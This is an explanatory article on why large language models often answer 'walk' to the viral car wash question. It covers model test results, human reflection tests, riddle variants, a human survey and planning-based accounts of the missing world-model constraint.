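# Why language models miss a request's unstated goal on simple practical questions

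## The car wash question and what it takes to answer it

The car wash question tests practical reasoning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It reads: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. When people began asking chatbots the question in February 2026, most of the models answered "walk."

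A user called Kévin posted the car wash question on Mastodon, a social network, on 15 February 2026. The post, *I want to wash my car*, included four images and invited readers to guess the output. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kévin had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and that all four said to walk. The question then spread to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where the thread drew 943 comments. A programmer named Ryan Allen published a set of tests to measure the failure across models.

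The distance in the question changed as people passed it on. It was 40 metres in the version that MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* reported, and 100 feet in a Reddit version that *The Carwash Test* put to nine AI systems. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes two reactions. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all, while defenders blamed the people asking, one of whom was accused of writing a "stupid and unclear example". Whether the example is unclear depends on what a correct answer requires.

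### The inference

The speaker wants a clean car, and the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The speaker and the car are presumably both at home. Walking would leave the car there, so the speaker should drive, even if the car wash were only ten metres away.

The speaker mentions washing the car, but the question asks only how to get to the car wash, so whoever answers has to keep the purpose of the trip in mind. That purpose is the *unstated goal*, which is what a person is trying to achieve when their question asks only about a means to it. The goal brings with it a *hidden constraint*, an unstated fact that rules out the tempting answer. Here, the constraint is that the car must be at the car wash. The distance of 50 metres is a *cue*, a stated detail that points towards the tempting answer. A model that answers "walk" has *missed the constraint*.

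Two steps in the reasoning are very safe guesses. The speaker doesn't say that the car is at home, or that they will wash it at the car wash rather than, for instance, buy shampoo there. Jo connects the difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that a reasoning program has no principled way to determine which unstated facts matter to an action.

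The same problem arises with other errands. Someone returning a rental car to an office 200 metres away asks whether to walk. Someone who needs new tyres asks whether to walk to the garage round the corner. A boat owner who has booked a repair at a dock a few minutes along the shore asks whether to walk or take the boat. In each case the hidden constraint is a *presence constraint*, meaning that an object has to be at the destination. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) changes the destination to a coffee shop for comparison, which removes the constraint and makes walking good advice. Two nearly identical questions, only one of which has the constraint, are *paired prompts*.

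*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests for a plan or a calculation in which an ordinary fact makes the task impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. A good reply has to reject the request, which is arguably harder than answering the car wash question, where one of the two options offered is right.

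### Fifty-three models

By late February, Wunderlich had run a larger test than Kévin's four screenshots. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the 50-metre question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through a single gateway. felix089 called Opper "my startup" when announcing the results on Hacker News in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, and the write-up recommends Opper's own tools for supplying models with context. The company has no obvious stake in which model does best, but it does have a stake in readers concluding that models need help.

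Wunderlich used no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can place before a user's message) and left every setting at the provider's default. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning. Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times, with no memory between calls.

On the single run 11 models chose drive and 42 chose walk. Only one of Anthropic's nine models got it right, and only one of OpenAI's twelve. Google managed three out of eight. All four of Meta's Llama models failed, as did all three from Mistral. The ten further runs came out like this:

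| "Drive" answers out of ten | Number of models | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | xAI's Grok-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and three from Google: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, Zhipu's GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | GLM-4.7, GLM-4.7 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | DeepSeek v3.2, MiniMax M2.1, two Kimi K2 Thinking models, two GPT-OSS models, Gemini 2.5 Pro EU |
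| 0 | 33 | Among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonar, every Llama and every Mistral model |

The ranking does not closely follow general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a light and fairly old model, was right every time, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times in ten. People also get the question wrong. In a survey of 10,000 people that Wunderlich commissioned, 71.5% gave the correct answer, which is to drive.

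The published scores hardly changed with repetition, although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse." On the single run, 11 of 53 answers were right (21%), and over ten runs, 106 of 530 were right (20%). The repetition did show how little one answer tells us about a model. Kimi K2.5 was right on the single run and then right five times out of ten, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single run and then right six times out of ten. Models were still getting the question wrong after its first month. In a later poll of models, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 28 of 44 votes went to walking, and in another Opper poll on the same question, 36 of 49 did.

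### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. In a step called *sampling*, the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and as the temperature rises, it picks unlikely tokens more often. Jo, who ran the question many times on one model, chose a temperature of 0.7 because at zero the answers would have been either all correct or all wrong.

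*The Model Says Walk* measures a model's preference with a *decision score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to "drive". A score above zero means the model favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. A score of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one in favour of walking, so drawing between the two words in proportion to their probabilities would give "drive" roughly one time in ten. (At a temperature of 0.7, the odds rise to about 23 to one.) A score of 13.8 means odds of nearly a million to one, so even someone who asked many times would probably never see "drive".

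Ten runs are too few to tell such models apart reliably. A model that answered "drive" a quarter of the time would still answer "walk" ten times in a row in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs. Wunderlich concludes that the right answer is not accessible at all to the 33 models that never gave it in ten runs. The data don't support that conclusion, and Sonar, one of the 33, is a counterexample because it had answered "drive" on the single run.

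### What the models wrote

The argument Sonar gave for "drive" had nothing to do with getting the car to the car wash. On the single run, Sonar and Sonar Pro, both models from the search company Perplexity, cited studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency and argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Sonar gave much the same argument in each of its ten further runs but concluded "walk", so the argument probably didn't determine its answer.

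So a count of "drive" answers can overstate how many models took the hidden constraint into account. This is easier to see at long distances. In another Opper poll, where the car wash was 8,500 metres away, 44 of 46 votes were for driving. Amazon's Nova Lite explained that the walk would be long and tiring, which is correct advice but does not mention that the car needs to be there.

Most of the wrong answers rely only on the short distance. In one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that walking 50 metres takes less than a minute. Others add reasons that would make sense for a different errand. In Opper's *10x run results*, the raw data from the test, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommends walking because it saves fuel, avoids parking and provides a little exercise.

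The strangest answers mention the car and recommend walking anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", but then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home. Jo got a very similar reply: "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive." Such answers were the rarest of the three kinds in Jo's experiments, and answers based only on distance were by far the most common. But the rare ones are the hardest to explain if the models' reasoning simply never includes the car.

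How much these explanations reveal about the way a model reached its answer depends on which it wrote first. Each token depends on the text before it, so the reasons can influence the answer only if they come before it. Wunderlich does not say in which order the models filled in the two fields, and the raw data don't show it because they list the answers and the reasonings separately. The order may also have differed between models. Opper lets a developer specify the fields that a model must fill in, but a provider's software can rearrange them. One developer complained on a Google forum, in *Output order in structured outputs*, that Gemini's interface put fields in alphabetical order. If Opper's fields were called "answer" and "reasoning", as the names in its data suggest, alphabetical order would have put the answer first. The quoted reasonings are therefore best read as a record of which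 arguments go with which answer.

### Writing before answering

A *chain of thought* is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A user can ask for one, for instance by adding "think step by step" to the question. It can help because each token the model writes depends on the text before it. Once the model has written "the car has to be at the car wash", it is more likely to answer "drive".

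A *reasoning model* is one whose developer has trained it to do this without being asked. As Ronacher explains, the intermediate thinking is ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad before the final answer. Companies usually hide it from users. Many models let the user or developer turn the thinking up, down or off, and some adjust the amount themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its software documentation that the GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning on a prompt they rate as easy, even at a high effort setting. A one-line question about a 50-metre trip looks very easy, so these models might answer it without reasoning.

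Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told the company's magazine that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. Several Hacker News readers made the same complaint about the models Wunderlich selected for the 53-model test, and felix089 replied that these were reasoning models. Wunderlich used the default settings, which differ between providers, so the scores probably mix models that reasoned at some length with models that hardly reasoned.

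### Three explanations

Researchers and commentators have offered three main explanations for the answer "walk". The first is that models have learned in training to match short distances with walking, and this shortcut overrides the goal, much as a snap judgement can in a person. The second is that models have no working picture of the situation, including where the car and the car wash are and what moves when someone walks or drives. The third is that models misread the question and give a reasonable answer to a different one, such as how best to cover 50 metres.

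## First view: a learned shortcut overrides the goal, as in human snap judgements

Walking is good advice for almost any trip of 50 metres. People who ask online how to get to a nearby shop or station are mostly told to walk, and language models train on a great deal of this advice. According to the first explanation, a model links short distances with walking so strongly that it recommends walking to the car wash, even though it has learned that a car has to be there to be washed. *BrainBench* (2026) takes this view, and Wu and colleagues call the influence of a conspicuous detail such as the distance "salience bias". In Wunderlich's test, 15 of the 53 models recommended walking in some of their ten runs and driving in others. Wunderlich thinks that in these models the shortcut competes with the correct reasoning, and that either can determine the answer on a given run.

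### How a network learns a shortcut

In training, a program gives the model a piece of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. The program doesn't check why a prediction was right, so the model can do well by relying on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*.

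In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen described a clear case of a learned shortcut in models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused words from the first, so they classified "the doctor paid the actor" as following from "the doctor was paid by the actor". In most of the training examples with shared words, the correct answer had been yes.

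The same could easily happen with short trips. Suppose that walking is the right advice in 999 of every 1,000 passages about a trip of under 100 metres (the figure is invented). A model that uses only the distance would be wrong on one passage in 1,000. Learning the exception would remove only that error, so training reinforces the rule much more strongly than the exception. People also seldom write the exception down. Someone who wants their car washed drives it to the car wash without asking anyone, and the training text probably contained very few questions like Kévin's before February 2026.

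*BrainBench* puts the number of examples behind the shortcut in the millions. This is presumably a guess, since developers rarely publish their training text, but the argument only requires that walking be right far more often than not. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, traces some of the biases in models to errors in the human writing they learned from. The argument here doesn't depend on such errors, because the advice to walk was correct where the models learned it.

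### The bat and the ball

People make a similar error with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) combined this puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is after 24 days, but the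 correct answer is after 47. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students. They solved 1.24 of the three puzzles on average. A third solved none, and 17% solved all three. The share who solved all three was 48% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 5% at the University of Toledo.

A low score alone doesn't show that people answered on impulse, since they might have tried to work out the answer and failed. Frederick had better evidence. Nearly everyone who missed the bat-and-ball puzzle answered 10 cents. Some people who correctly answered five cents had first written 10 and crossed it out, but nobody had done the reverse. The people who answered 10 cents also thought the puzzle was easy, estimating that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered correctly estimated 62%. And people did much better when the puzzle was about a banana and a bagel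 that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more. No answer comes to mind right away with those numbers, so they had to calculate.

Kahneman and Frederick had already proposed an explanation, *attribute substitution*, in 2002. A person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead, without noticing. In a passage quoted in drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), they point out that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is a plausible price for a ball. The easier question behind "walk" would be whether 50 metres is too far to go on foot. Attribute substitution can happen even when a person understands the words. Someone who answers 10 cents usually knows what "a dollar more" means, and sees the mistake as soon as someone explains it.

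According to *Illusions of reflection* (2025), a new item for such a test must have a wrong answer that seems obvious and a single right answer that people can reach by reflecting, and it must differ substantially from published items. The car wash question met these conditions when it appeared, assuming the car is at home. It no longer meets the last condition, because people have discussed it so widely that newer models may have trained on the answer.

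### The Moses illusion

Unlike the bat-and-ball puzzle, the car wash question takes no algebra, so a closer human parallel is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson, who introduced the question in 1981, found that 52% of their 61 participants fell for such questions. Moses fits the biblical setting well enough that people don't check the name.

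In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a counterpart in language models, which they call a *semantic illusion*. It is a confident wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly when someone rephrases it without adding hints, or changes the instructions or sampling settings. If no such change helps, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't reach it. They recommend trying about ten rephrasings. More may be safer, because the right answer to a typical question of this kind turned up in only four or five of 30 phrasings on the two models they tested.

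The definition works less well for a choice between two words. A model with no knowledge of car washes would still sometimes answer "drive", and Sonar's output justified that answer on the grounds that walkers need food. For the car wash question, a right answer should count as evidence of knowledge only if it comes with the right reason.

### Tests on successive GPT models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave both kinds of question to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The original puzzles and their solutions were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers used 150 new reflection puzzles and 50 new questions with a false detail. For example, they asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. When a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they reset it and asked where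 the church is. They counted the first answer as an intuitive error only if the model then answered correctly. They also gave the same questions to 455 people.

| | Reflection puzzles: correct | Reflection puzzles: tempting answer | False-detail questions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

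The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Tempting but wrong answers became common only once models could follow the question, and the later versions of GPT-3 gave them more often than people did. These answers largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT usually wrote out its working on the reflection puzzles, so the team tested whether this explained its correct answers. When told to give the shortest possible answer and no reasoning, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right, though it now gave the tempting answer 10% of the time. The team also made GPT-3 write out its working by adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem". GPT-3's tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because its algebra was often faulty and led to other wrong answers.

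Solved examples helped more. Given two, GPT-3 went from 2% to 92% correct on puzzles like the one about the machines, which it could solve by repeating a number from the question. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had trained on enough similar puzzles to answer them directly. They think this is less likely for the false-detail questions, which have little in common with one another.

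### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

Models often fail when someone changes a familiar puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong, as we would expect if they do well on puzzles because they have seen similar ones. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in an accident, and the surgeon due to operate on the boy says "he's my son"; the surgeon is his mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reports that models still answer "his mother" when the riddle is changed so that the mother dies instead, and compares the error with the Moses illusion.

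*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes the same behaviour on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant should then switch. Several models still recommended switching in a version where the contestant should not. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Eleven models were almost perfect on the originals but did clearly worse than people on the variations, even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

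*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), the most informative of these experiments, compares models and people on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, because three days have passed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions, and most of their errors there came from looking for a trick. The 100 people in the study solved 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the altered versions.

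Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised the riddles, by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original but the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A stored answer triggered by the wording would produce this pattern, whereas a general weakness in reasoning would lower both scores.

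One could object that looking for a trick is sensible, because almost every text that looks like a riddle contains one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular question has one. The same objection and reply could apply to the car wash question. "Walk" is a sensible answer for anyone who knows only the distance, but the question also mentions the car.

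The results count against a close likeness to people, since the models and the people overused different habits and made opposite mistakes. People tended to take a question literally, which is less work and usually enough, while models tended to treat anything in the form of a riddle as a riddle. This may also help explain why models that do well on reflection puzzles got the car wash question wrong, since the puzzles are recognisable as puzzles, while the car wash question looks like a request for everyday advice.

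### Reflection tests and reasoning models

None of the nine models in the riddle experiment used extended thinking. Experiments on reasoning models have given mixed results. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) had models play hundreds of people and take two reflection tests in character. One question is how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, and the correct answer is none, because it's a hole. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking, got full marks on both tests every time, even when its character was supposed to be unreflective. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tempting wrong answer only once in 2,400 answers.

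Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting wrong answers, and on one of the tests it gave them as often as people did. But these were not snap judgements, because most of the errors went away when Weatherhead and colleagues turned off the model's thinking. This suggests that the model needed the thinking to imitate a careless person.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning models with similar models that weren't reasoning to test whether more thinking reduces bias. Each of the 30 management scenarios had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature that sways people. The reasoning models were no less biased. Their average bias was 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be chance. Of six biases, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number draws an estimate towards itself, clearly affected the models in the same direction as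 people, and it didn't shrink as the models thought for longer.

Anchoring is the bias closest to the car wash error, because in both a number in the prompt influences the answer. But Kraishan's result is weaker evidence about the car wash error than it looks. Some of the models did very little reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 620 tokens on average of a possible 8,192, and GPT-5.1 wrote fewer than 120. The scenarios also contained no fact that, like the missing car, settles the question once it is considered.

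Medical diagnosis does have such facts. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on cases where one piece of evidence rules out the usual diagnosis, and examined how DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B went wrong. Sometimes a model never mentioned the evidence in its reasoning, and sometimes it mentioned the evidence but chose the usual diagnosis anyway. The most advanced models, such as GPT-5, also invented mechanisms to make the evidence fit that diagnosis, so a model can use its reasoning to defend the shortcut as well as to correct it. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same when it suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

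### What the survey of 10,000 people shows

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements for AI developers, asked 10,000 people whether to walk or drive to the car wash, the same two options the models had. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive and 28.5% chose to walk. Wunderlich's write-up reports this survey, but the results don't support its claim that any human "instinctively knows" to drive.

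With that many respondents, the margin of error from sampling is under one percentage point. A more serious worry is that people tapping one of two buttons for a survey platform have little reason to read carefully. If a share *c* of them pressed a button at random and the rest were right with probability *p*, then 0.715 = 0.5*c* + *p*(1 − *c*). If 20% pressed at random, the rest were right about 77% of the time, and if 40% did, the rest were right about 86% of the time. Careless clicking could therefore explain some of the wrong answers, but it would have to be very common, at 57% of respondents, to explain all of them.

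Asking a similar group about a coffee shop 50 metres away would help estimate how many people press at random. Those people would choose "drive" about half the time there too, so the number of "drive" answers would roughly indicate how many there are.

Even without careless clicking, the survey couldn't show that the wrong answers were snap judgements. Wunderlich says that the respondents had "no time to think" but reports no response times. If the walkers answered on impulse, they should on the whole have been quicker than people who considered walking and then thought of the car. The survey also didn't collect reasons, so we don't know how many of the 2,850 were thinking about the distance, and how many pictured the car already at the car wash or took the question for a joke. Nor did it let respondents reconsider, as psychologists often do after asking for a first answer under time pressure.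 If most of the walkers switched to "drive" on reflection, the case for a snap judgement would be strong. Frederick had evidence of this sort for the bat-and-ball puzzle, in the crossed-out answers. His most basic finding was that people who get the puzzle wrong nearly all give the same wrong answer, but the survey couldn't test for this because it offered only one wrong answer.

Wunderlich also compares the survey with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, and concludes that GPT-5 is about as reliable as the average human. But the survey measures how many people answered correctly on a single try, while the ten runs measure how often one model did. Most people would presumably give the same answer if asked again a minute later. Seven out of ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

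### Fast and slow thinking in a model

Psychologists often describe errors on the reflection test using two kinds of thinking. *System 1* is fast and automatic, and *System 2* is slow and takes effort. Someone who answers 10 cents has given the System 1 answer without using System 2 to check it. The comparison with language models holds as a description of the error. The answer "walk" comes easily, seems obviously right, and is wrong because of something the model very probably knows.

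People and models are also both easy to correct, but this is weaker evidence in a model's case, because a user who replies "but the car is at home" has supplied the missing fact, and models tend to agree with whoever is correcting them. A fairer test would be to ask a neutral "are you sure?" of models that answered "drive" as well as those that answered "walk". If both groups changed their answers equally often, the corrections would show only that models give way under pressure.

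The cause differs from the human one, because a language model doesn't have two systems. As Hagendorff and colleagues explain, it produces every token by the same automatic process, whether the token is part of the reasoning or the answer. But a model that reasons first can draw on its written reasoning when it answers, much as a person uses a notepad. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, skip its reasoning by starting its reply with the words "The answer is:". On a maths problem whose answer is 211, the model consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25.

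Another difference is that people avoid System 2 partly because it is tiring, while a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for biases in models, argues that these biases resemble human ones but come from statistical patterns in the training data, whereas human shortcuts developed under evolutionary pressure and limited resources. So what helps people avoid these errors may not help models.

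### What the view predicts

The decision score is positive when a model leans towards "walk". According to the shortcut explanation, the short distance raises the score and the need to have the car there lowers it, so the model gets the question wrong when the distance has the larger effect. Errors should therefore become more common as the car wash gets closer, with more "walk" answers at 20 metres than at two kilometres. *The Model Says Walk* tested this prediction by varying the distance.

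Thinking before answering should help if the model's reasoning mentions the car. Three sentences about fuel and exercise would only add more reasons to walk. If this explanation is right, the content of the reasoning should matter more than its length, and an early mention of the car should make "drive" much more likely.

Finally, if this view is right, a model that answers "walk" should still have the relevant knowledge. When asked directly, it should be able to state that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and that the car will still be at home if its owner walks. If it can't, the mistake isn't caused by a shortcut overriding that knowledge.

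## Second view: the model has no working picture of the situation

A shortcut can only override knowledge that the model has and could have used. According to the second explanation, the model lacks that knowledge because it never works out where the car is or what would move it. A language model learns to predict text, which it can often do without keeping track of such things. For example, it can repeat the usual advice about short trips without representing a car or a street. Researchers use the term *world model* for a representation that a system can use to work out what an action would do.

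Another viral question supports this view better than the car wash question does. IBM recounts that Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos about chatbots, told several of them that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The cup is upside down. The models replied that nobody could drink from it, and when Nguyen turned it the right way up on camera, ChatGPT concluded that it must be a reversible cup. The common advice to walk might explain the car wash mistake, but it's hard to think of any common advice that would explain this one. Anyone who pictured the cup would turn it over, though the models may have accepted Nguyen's description of which end was the top.

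### The question as a planning problem

Planning programs have kept an explicit picture of the situation since the early 1970s. A programmer describes the starting state and the goal, and lists each action's *preconditions* (what must be true beforehand) and *effects* (what it changes). In the car wash question, the owner and the car start at home, and the goal is a clean car.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
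|---|---|---|
| Wash the car | The car is at the car wash | The car is clean |
| Walk | The owner is at home | The owner is at the car wash |
| Drive | The owner and the car are at home | The owner and the car are at the car wash |

The program can work backwards from the goal. Only washing makes the car clean, so washing is the last step. Washing requires the car to be at the car wash, but the car is at home, so an earlier step has to move it. Driving moves the car, while walking doesn't, and the preconditions for driving hold at the start, so the plan is to drive and then wash. The program never uses the distance, which would matter only if two plans reached the goal and the program had to choose the easier one.

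A small mistake in the table can produce the wrong answer. Suppose the programmer writes that washing requires the owner to be at the car wash, but forgets to require that the car be there too. According to the table, walking and driving now both lead to a clean car, so a program that ranks short walks above short drives will choose walking. So we can't tell from the answer "walk" whether a model has no picture of the situation or has a picture with one fact missing.

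Some replies recommend walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which is impossible because the car is still at home. These replies reflect that the car has to go through the wash, but not where it is. They are probably the best evidence for this view that the car wash question has produced. But even together with the other wrong replies that mention the need for the car, they made up only about a tenth of the 58 failures in Jo's experiment. They also have a more mundane explanation, since a model that has already written "walk" may go on to write whatever reconciles that advice with the need for the car.

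Other replies describe the trip accurately but leave out the errand. One that IBM prints warns that driving would take longer because of starting the car, pulling out and "finding a spot". It correctly implies that the car would end up at the car wash and need a parking space, but it leaves out that the car is there to be washed.

### The frame problem and the list of preconditions

People use the name "frame problem", which Jo applies to the car wash question, for two different problems, and often mix in a third.

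McCarthy and Hayes came across the original frame problem while trying to prove, in formal logic, that one person could phone another by looking up a number and dialling it. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because logic alone doesn't supply such facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a program with *M* actions and *N* properties would need almost *M* × *N* statements about what each action leaves unchanged. Researchers wanted to replace these statements with one default rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, and they have more or less succeeded. In the car wash question, the equivalent fact is that walking leaves the car at home.

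Listing an action's preconditions is a separate difficulty, the *qualification problem*. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list gets, someone can always add to it. Washing a car likewise requires that the car wash is open and has water, and that the owner can pay. McCarthy's remedy is to assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. He points out that those facts must include all the relevant ones. Someone who applied this rule to the car wash but overlooked that the car has to be there would conclude that walking is fine.

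Most of the wrong answers miss a precondition, that the car must be at the car wash, so the question is closer to the qualification problem than to the frame problem McCarthy and Hayes originally described. It is a fairly easy case of the qualification problem. The rowing boat example is hard because the list of preconditions never ends, but the car's presence would be near the top of anyone's list. Only the replies that recommend walking and then driving through the wash look like the original frame problem, because they miss that walking leaves the car where it was.

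Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, later used the name "frame problem" for the much wider question of how anyone works out which facts are relevant to what they are doing. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* uses the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. Similarly, leaving the car at home matters on a trip to the car wash but not on a trip to a coffee shop.

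Jo's description and one of Jo's results both fit this wider problem. In one version of the experiment, Jo told the model that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic in the driveway. The original question leaves out this starting state, but even with it, the model recommended driving in only six of 20 replies, so having the fact was evidently not enough. Still, calling this the frame problem doesn't explain much. The label means only that the model failed to treat the car's location as relevant, which we could already see from the answer.

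### A formal version with hand-written rules

In *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, Soru (2026) uses the car wash question to argue that AI systems need an explicit model of the world. Soru proposes storing knowledge as general rules, called axioms, and short statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a probability. Actions change the statements, and observations update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

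Soru solves the question by working backwards, much as the planning program does. The goal requires that something wash the car. Under the axioms, only a car wash can do that, and whatever washes the car must be in the same place as the car. The car starts out with its owner, away from the car wash, so any plan has to move it, and Soru concludes that the owner should drive.

Probabilities play no part in this derivation, but they could. Soru requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*). Since washing implies being in the same place,

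*P*(the car wash washes the car) ≤ *P*(the car is at the car wash).

If the owner walks, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the left-hand side must be too, however short the walk.

The reasoning is sound, but Soru supplied nearly everything that the models miss. The second axiom is the hidden constraint. Soru also had to translate the question into statements, include the car's location and choose these two axioms from everything that is true of cars. That choice is easy for someone who already knows the answer. The program only has to make a short deduction, which was not the hard part. The first axiom shows a drawback of writing rules by hand, because taken literally it rules out washing a car at home with a bucket and sponge.

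A language model may be able to write such rules. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a problem on which conventional search methods took 50 to 55 seconds and examined about 275,000 possibilities to find a seven-step plan. The same methods became fast when the researchers added a few preconditions that a language model had proposed. The model could also write a valid seven-step plan on its own in 1.1 seconds. This is a single worked example, but it suggests that models can name preconditions when asked.

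### Who thinks models lack a world model

Soru draws a much larger conclusion, that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence while their knowledge consists of statistical associations between pieces of text. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long made a similar argument. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". LeCun has a large stake in this claim, because his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models that learn from images, video and other data besides text.

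In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun, Gamble summarises the position as the claim that systems trained to predict tokens don't understand the world. CNIL, the French data protection authority, makes a similar point in *From language models to world models*, saying that language models can describe how to drive a car but "operate within symbols, not within space and time".

These claims are about language models in general and are not based on the car wash question. The argument from silly mistakes more closely resembles one associated with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructs it in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. According to this argument, GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make, and anyone who could model the world wouldn't make them, so GPT lacks this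 ability. Feeding it more data would only produce something like a giant lookup table. This is an opponent's summary of Marcus, but many people read the car wash answers the same way.

Alexander replies that people don't have a tidy world model either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. The survey Wunderlich commissioned gives this reply some support, because some people in it chose to walk, and nobody would conclude that they don't know where their cars are.

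### Evidence that models keep track of situations

Predicting text doesn't strictly require a world model, but training may produce one. A model that keeps track of who is where and who has what will better predict how a story continues.

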